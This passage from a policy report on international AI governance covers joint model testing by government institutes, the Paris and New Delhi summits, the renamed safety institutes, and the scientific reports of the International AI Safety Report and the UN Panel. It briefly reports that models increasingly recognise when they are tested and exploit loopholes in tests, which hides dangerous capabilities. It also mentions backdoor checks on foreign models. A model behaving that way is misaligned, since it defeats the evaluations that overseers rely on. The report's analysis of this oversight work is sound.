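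Such a system also needs a pass mark, but there is no universal standard. The Singaporean paper suggests identifying a few failures that are never acceptable and, for the rest, comparing the system with its previous version, similar systems or a human doing the same job. It acknowledges that results from such tests are hard to compare across settings. Realistic testing is therefore in tension with the Network's main aim, since a test designed around one bank's chatbot provides little information about another's.

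*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators share information by default. They should explain their purpose, methods and settings, declare any conflict of interest and report confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for instance, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better. But evaluators should withhold working jailbreaks, test questions about weapons, and enough of each benchmark to detect contamination. The paper doesn't specify how much of a benchmark that is, but suggests it may have to be a large proportion, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

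Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. The Canadian answer is to disclose different amounts to the public, to trusted bodies such as the Network's members, and to the developer. One institute could then check another's dangerous test without publishing it. However, members still have the same reasons for caution as when they founded the Network.

The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited money, staff and access start from the decision the test will inform and ask which results would change it. For example, a hospital should not pay for a test if no plausible score would affect whether it buys a system. If the results could change the decision, evaluators should begin with a quick, cheap test, go further only if it finds something, and state the limitations clearly. The July guidance did not specify which of its many steps an evaluator with few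 resources should prioritize.

Members had also disagreed in San Diego about how flexible a template for reporting results should be and whether every test needs a risk model, which is a theory of how whatever the test measures could lead to harm. Without one, a minister cannot tell from a score on hacking puzzles whether a power station is in more danger.

### What the work has changed

The joint exercises have most clearly changed how the members test together. After the pilot, they agreed on prompts before running the hacking tests. After the second exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them. Less is public about whether any institute changed its own tests, including the British and American tests of unreleased models, which took place outside the joint exercises.

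The guidance seems to spread the methods of the best-resourced institutes more than it changes them. It draws on a British method for elicitation and a Singaporean guide to testing applications, as well as the NIST publication it was meant to complement. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of its centre's efforts. The guidance is still useful to small private evaluators, who would otherwise have to repeat the institutes' mistakes.

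The joint tests do not appear to have changed any company's decision to release a model. The models named in the first two exercises were already public, and the Network stated in 2025 that its results should not be taken as evidence about whether a system was fit for release. The findings do seem to have reached people who design companies' tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, links to the Network's language report in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The link is not evidence that any company strengthened its safeguards as a result.

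The Network's reports also do not name a formal standard that has adopted its methods. The Network's methods are most likely to gain legal weight through the EU, whose code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. An evaluator who followed the Network's guidance would collect much of the necessary evidence, but the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

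The joint tests can be criticized for mostly examining older or smaller open models, when the greatest risks come from the newest ones. The members thought two of the pilot's three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models. Findings about testing methods can also become outdated. Raising the text limit did not help a model that failed nearly 90% of its attempts on Cybench, but Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide the abilities of a more capable model.

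The argument for starting with open models is that institutes need comparable methods first. Any institute can run an open model on its own computers and share the complete transcripts without a company's permission. If the three institutes had first tested an unreleased model together, Singapore's parsing error could have been mistaken for a real difference in ability, and the model's developer might have had good reason to dispute all their results.

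This defence of the pilot is convincing, but it weakens with each exercise. By July 2025, the members had tested a closed model as an agent, so they were not limited to open ones. They had also learned enough about prompts, graders and logs to try the same methods on current frontier models, at least those already on sale. That would show whether the members' scores still agree when a model can solve most of the tasks or detects that it is being tested.

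## From Paris to New Delhi: the summits turn from safety to adoption, 2025–2026

While the institutes refined their tests, the governments hosting the summits turned to other subjects. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the Paris summit added public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure to the agenda. By the New Delhi summit, the main aim was to spread the use of AI and help countries develop with it.

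### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), compared with about 150 at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present an optimistic view of AI.

The final statement was on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories favoured a human-centric approach based on rights and ethics, and wanted urgent action on inequality and more help for developing countries. They also noted that the summit was the first to discuss AI's energy use. Business Standard counted 58 signatory countries, plus the EU and the African Union, while the Law Gazette counted 60, including China. The United States and Britain did not sign.

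Some work on safety continued in Paris. The summit was the deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also introduced a reporting system for the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 wrote for AI developers in 2023. Companies use the system to disclose how they follow the code, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) explains.

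The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* reported that it had objected to wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit suggests a broader objection. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and made four main points:

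- American AI should remain the world's gold standard, with the United States as other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must be free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive.

Vance complained about the EU's rules on online content and data protection and warned foreign governments not to tighten rules on American technology companies. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). But he did ask for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

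Vance also argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies. This is a serious objection to rules that apply to every business, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and paperwork. It is weaker against safety duties that cover only frontier models, since very few companies can afford to train one.

The British government had nearly the opposite complaint. It agreed with much of the statement but thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

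Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to see what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The complaint about governance is indeed puzzling, because the declaration from Britain's own summit at Bletchley was also vague about governance. The complaint about security is easier to believe, because the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and within days of the Paris summit the British government added "security" to its institute's name.

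### New names in London and Washington

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

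The institute's earlier tests largely support them. By May 2024 it had examined the cyber, chemical and biological dangers that Kyle named in Munich, and models acting on their own. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not afford to ignore those risks, although the new name could have implied that only human attackers mattered.

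Some of the institute's work did change. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including fraud and using AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department.

Birtwistle saw a pivot from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, arguing that weaknesses in frontier models make them a security risk in military use. Bias had never been central to the institute's published tests, so excluding it cut little existing work. But the exclusion ended any hope that the institute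 would expand to deal with discrimination, one of the harms critics at Bletchley had called urgent.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

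Many of CAISI's tasks were similar to its predecessor's. It stayed inside NIST, and its staff would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American taskforce on national security testing, founded in November 2024, had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

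Other tasks reflected the new administration's priorities. CAISI would assess the AI systems of "adversaries" for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and follow the state of international competition. It has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. CAISI would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Its tests would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. That wording may leave less room for dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, such as losing control of a future model.

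Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to promoting innovation, speed and competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the opposite view and welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie seems right that testing has continued, but Carvao also seems right that its purpose has changed. The renamed institute tests models alongside the EU's AI Office, and it now also has to resist European rules that Washington considers excessive.

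NIST also took "safety" out of the name of the consortium of outside organisations that had worked with US AISI. It told the consortium to focus on innovation and adoption, though the six task groups still deal with measurement and evaluation. A later version of CAISI's task list, published by NIST, still includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

### The Network drops "safety" from its name

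By the time the Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, its two most active founders had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The members also dropped the word from the Network's name, changing it to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. CAISI hosted the meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and company representatives took part.

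The UK Government attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the old word no longer suited the group. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mainly about trust, which he called the foundation of progress. The new name may also have made it easier for the American government to stay in the group, though no member said so.

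There is little evidence that the Network's practical work changed. It kept the same ten members. In San Diego they discussed automated evaluations, which they had been running together since 2024, and seven months later they issued their first guidance on the subject. But their agenda had narrowed somewhat. At the founding meeting in San Francisco they had also discussed risk assessment and harmful synthetic content, whereas the new name covers only the study and measurement of advanced AI.

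Dropping the word "safety" could matter more for what the members choose to measure. They left San Diego disagreeing about whether every test needs a risk model. An institute with a safety mandate has an obvious reason to ask for one, but a body devoted to measurement could spend years improving tests of harmless capabilities.

### The New Delhi summit

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first of the series in a developing country. India opened it to the public, and about 300,000 people came, according to Brookings. Brookings researchers who took part thought it was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

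India published the declaration on 21 February, a day late. The government said it had used the extra time to collect more signatures. The text, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars, each with at least one voluntary initiative:

- *Democratizing AI resources:* affordable access to computing and other basic inputs, with a charter on spreading them.
- *Economic growth and social good:* a "Global AI Impact Commons" of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy.
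- *Secure and trusted AI:* a "Trusted AI Commons" of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- *Science:* an international network of institutions that use AI in research.
- *Access for social empowerment:* a platform for sharing experience of putting AI to social use.
- *Human capital:* principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- *Resilience, innovation and efficiency:* principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

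The governments mostly "take note of" these initiatives, which commits them to less than "adopt" or "endorse" would. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety", "risk" and "harm" never appear.

The signatories came closest to discussing danger in two short paragraphs on secure and trusted AI. They wrote that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised the value of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) called the tone cautious on risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither example. At Bletchley, governments had accepted that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

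Company leaders were less restrained in New Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence was possible within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested AI might raise India's economic growth to 25% a year, though he admitted the figure might sound absurd.

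#### Who endorsed the declaration

The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration has grown. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. Later reports give 91, which in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* includes both countries and organisations. The foreign ministry's list has since reached 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

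All ten members of the Network are on that list, as are Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not on this list.

The American signature was the most surprising after Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings concluded that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was harsher, telling the news agency AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda had the industry's approval and would not meaningfully protect the public. These explanations are compatible, since signing a text without duties committed the American government to almost nothing.

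China also endorsed the declaration but took little part in the summit. One participant described the Chinese presence as "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The meeting coincided with Chinese New Year, and China and India are strategic rivals. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, therefore signed the same text, as they had at Bletchley, but had little opportunity to discuss it in New Delhi.

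#### What companies promised

Companies announced two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

Under the first commitment, companies will help produce evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, they will work with governments on test questions and expertise for neglected languages and cultures. Participants remain free to choose their own tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

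Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the commitments made no overt mention of earlier efforts to coordinate action on AI risks. At Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to stop if they could not stay below them. The New Delhi commitments deal with much less contentious matters. The second commitment could still improve safety, because the Network's joint tests had found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. That depends on whether companies test their safeguards in other languages or only how well their products work.

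### The four summits compared

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 |
| Signatories of the main texts | 28 countries and the EU at the time | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 to 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February; 90 and two on the later official list |
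| United States and China | Both signed | United States only | China only | Both signed |
| Binding content | None | None | None | None |
| Safety content | Possible catastrophic harm; plan for testing new models | Company thresholds and safety frameworks; cooperation between institutes | General principles; reporting system for the G7 code | Two paragraphs on security; shared tools |
| Participants | About 150 representatives, by invitation | Leaders online, then a meeting of ministers; 16 companies made commitments | More than 1,000 | About 300,000, including the public |

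The number of signatories more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the number of participants grew about two-thousandfold. The practical measures on severe risks all date from the first two meetings.

### Who took part, and what they obtained

The Paris and New Delhi summits were open to far more people than Bletchley, though multi-stakeholder participation can also mean speaking at a summit or influencing what governments agree. More than 100 countries sent representatives to New Delhi, and engineers, students and campaigners could attend without belonging to a delegation. But crowds and poor organisation kept some speakers from their own panels. After the organisers restricted entry at short notice, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty.

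Attending the summit did not give people a say in its declaration. EU governments received a revised draft on 10 February, six days before the summit opened, in the Council of the European Union's restricted-circulation document *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version differs from that draft only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of signatories. India was responsible for the text, and other governments had probably commented on an earlier draft. On 20 February, after most visitors had had their chance to speak, Perrigo could report little about the declaration beyond a single sentence.

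Paris followed a similar timetable. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every EU member state had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit. Governments usually settle these statements in advance because dozens of delegations cannot draft one in two days. Anyone who wants to influence a declaration therefore has to reach the officials weeks before the summit, which is easier for a large company with a government affairs department than for a small charity.

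Companies benefited considerably from the New Delhi summit. Many announced deals with Indian partners, and India expected more than $200 billion of investment over the following two years. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The American delegation promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models, with help from government lenders and a new "Tech Corps" inside the Peace Corps. The declaration also endorsed voluntary, company-led security measures, the approach the industry prefers.

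Civil society groups gained mostly a chance to speak. Organisations such as The Future Society and AI Safety Connect led discussions on safety and evaluation, where speakers described how hard it is to test models that have outgrown existing benchmarks. Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that she had hoped for real work on governance that included civil society, and that she found more emphasis on cooperation and shared tools than she expected. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power supply and the effect on artists.

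One tangible result came from outside the declaration. The OECD was preparing a second version of the reporting system it had introduced in Paris, and planned to include some recommendations from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Outsiders seem to have had more influence over this technical document, which officials could revise gradually, than over the declaration, which leaders had to announce on a fixed day.

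### Wider support and weaker content

Kak's criticism suggests that India won broad support by asking for very little. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, questions whether broad support is useful. He told Perrigo that a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop the most advanced systems, so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". If he is right, a short agreement between the American and Chinese governments would do more for safety than a declaration by 90 governments.

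Leicht is right about who builds the models, but other countries buy them. Trager and colleagues' certification plan, for instance, depends on enough countries refusing products from badly regulated jurisdictions. Speakers of Telugu or Kiswahili can also find failures that an English-speaking laboratory would miss. Countries that fear exclusion from AI's benefits have little reason to help enforce rules written without them, particularly if they suspect the rules protect American companies.

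The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, defended the declaration on similar grounds. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build binding ones on top of them. They could, but the New Delhi text gives them little to build on. It notes the importance of "security aspects" without identifying a problem that a law should solve. A treaty negotiator could instead start from the Bletchley signatories' agreement that AI might cause catastrophic harm, or from the Seoul companies' promise to set thresholds.

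The change of government in Washington and the hosts' own priorities probably contributed more to the loss of content than wider membership did. In 2023, the United States and China both signed a statement about catastrophic harm, along with 26 other countries and the EU. In Paris, the United States did not support even a text that Britain considered too weak on security. India wanted investment and wider access to AI, and the American government wanted customers without foreign regulation, so neither had much reason to press for strong language on risk.

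The wide and narrow approaches could in principle coexist, with summits including as many countries as possible while the Network's ten members continued their technical work. But the institutes cannot make political decisions, and the leaders who can make them now spend most of their time together on subjects other than safety. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, three days after India published the declaration, leaders had no summit coming up soon where they could discuss the change.

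### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026 at AI for Good, an annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The 2027 AI for Good conference will take place back to back with the summit.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss government set out the summit's broad outlines in August. According to NDTV, Switzerland's two priorities are to promote AI as a source of prosperity for all and to encourage the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of the technology. The Swiss expect governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Rosti also wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue. The host has changed every time so far,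 and no permanent secretariat tracks the promises made at earlier summits. Geneva already has many international organisations, and it hosted a separate UN dialogue on AI in July 2026.

The gap between summits has grown each time. Just over six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi, and sixteen will pass before Geneva. By then, the companies' Seoul commitments will be more than three years old. The published priorities do not make clear whether governments will ask the companies how they have kept those commitments.

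## Shared scientific assessment and the United Nations process, 2024–2026

At Bletchley, governments also backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and work on it continued while later summits turned to other subjects. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, which now appears about once a year. In 2025 the United Nations created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), and an annual meeting of governments that would hear its findings. Both groups of scientists review existing research, rather than testing models themselves, to tell governments what is known and what remains uncertain.

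### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report from the start. Britain commissioned it, and UK AISI provides a secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works, shares the secretariat's work. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the text:

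1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the chapters, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
2. A consolidated draft goes to an advisory panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers and the chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Panel members gave only technical feedback. A government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it, because the writing team had full discretion over the content and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it.

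The report deals with disagreement mostly by describing the range of possibilities. For instance, it says that AI progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. The published procedure includes no vote and no way for a government to enter a formal dissent, so one country cannot block a finding. No country has formally accepted the findings, and a disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government.

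China nominated an adviser, although it does not belong to the Network. The United States, whose government is best placed to regulate most of the leading developers, did not nominate one for the 2026 edition. American expertise was still well represented. Several of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

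### From the interim report to the second edition

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The team finished writing the full edition in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that was much better than its predecessors at programming and scientific reasoning, so Bengio described these results in a note at the front.

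He then introduced shorter "key updates" between editions because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The next full edition followed in February 2026.

By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the length of these tasks doubled about every seven and a half months or faster.

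The other change was that safety tests before release had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This is a problem for the institutes, because testing is their main tool. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

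The second edition also covers fewer subjects. It drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN Panel.

Lawmakers appear to have used the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy specialists. Some participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. They also discussed California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw partly on the report. Any effect on the summits is harder to see. The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi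 declaration, which does not use the word "risk".

### The UN Panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted without a vote the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies (UN General Assembly, 2025).

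The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and submit a list of proposed members to the General Assembly for appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Guterres chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

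Their job is to write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter briefs on particular subjects as needed. The reports must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The mandate does not cover military AI.

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it objected to the Panel when the members were appointed. Its delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. The first objection is weak, because the Panel has no authority and cannot recommend policy. The second is stronger, because although the criteria were public, UN bodies screened the candidates and the Secretary-General drew up the final list. The Panel has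 two American and two Chinese members.

#### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings four months later in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Their central conclusion was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

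Much of the report concerns the unequal distribution of AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The Panel also describes AI failures in languages that developers neglect. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

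The Panel's members broadly agreed with the report, but none had to endorse every point. Where studies conflict, the Panel gives both results. In the United States, for example, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

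The Panel's forty members had a few months to cover topics ranging from agriculture to cyberattacks, so they could not examine the evidence very deeply. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for later publications, whereas Bengio's other team sends its drafts to outside reviewers before publishing. The UN describes the July report as a baseline and expects a comprehensive one in 2027.

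#### How independent the Panel is

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute over the Panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any means by which governments might influence the Panel. The two sides agreed more readily on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

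Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from rivalry between UN agencies. According to Oweke, they preferred a secretariat drawn from several agencies to one run by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies' staff. The editors answer to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, gave money or other support.

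The resolution did not specify who would write the Panel's rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the first report does not explain how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. In that report, the Panel calls existing forums, including the summits and the Network, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for continuous talks between governments, developers and scientists. That may be right, but the Panel's independence matters here because the passage comes close to a recommendation and favours the UN, which set up the Panel.

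### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

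The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and using the technology in ways that preserve liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation, so the American government was more involved than its objection to the Panel might suggest.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers, data and skilled staff. Most other groups put safety first. Bengio and Ressa presented the Panel's report but declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their work.

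The main product of the meeting was a summary by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI, and closing them requires sustained investment.
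- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

None of the four deals specifically with severe risks from frontier models, although safe and trustworthy AI had its own session. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says civil society groups wanted the summary to go much further and include prohibitions on, among other things, social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and AI that increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were fairly positive about Geneva. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, though others found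 the debate abstract.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That review may determine whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not specify a host or date for a third Dialogue.

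### The comparison with the climate panel

Both groups of scientists resemble the climate panel, the IPCC, which also reviews existing research. They differ mainly in how much governments control.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment, and the writers decide | None, though the General Assembly appoints the members | They help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
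| Interval | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| What participants agree to | Nobody has to endorse the whole text | Members agree broadly, not on every point | Governments agree on the wording of the summary |

IPCC scientists write the reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. If a delegation objects to a sentence, the scientists and the other delegations look for wording that everyone accepts and the evidence supports. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. Governments do not approve the *International AI Safety Report* line by line, so nobody can hold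 them to its wording in the same way.

The delay would matter much more for AI. The UN Panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, this length would more than triple between annual reports and, if the trend lasted, grow more than a thousandfold over six years. A summary that took six years to produce would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

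Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the same approval process were used for AI, the United States and China would each have to accept every line about their own companies.

There are options between full approval and none. Before the UN resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the Panel's working groups publish updates every six months, first as preliminary drafts and then in final form after consulting an expert committee. A separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes, which would place objections next to the findings they concerned without delaying publication. The resolution allows for briefs and regular updates but does not include the council. This seems a missed opportunity, because footnotes would show which governments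 accept a finding without giving any of them a veto.

### Two reports on the same technology

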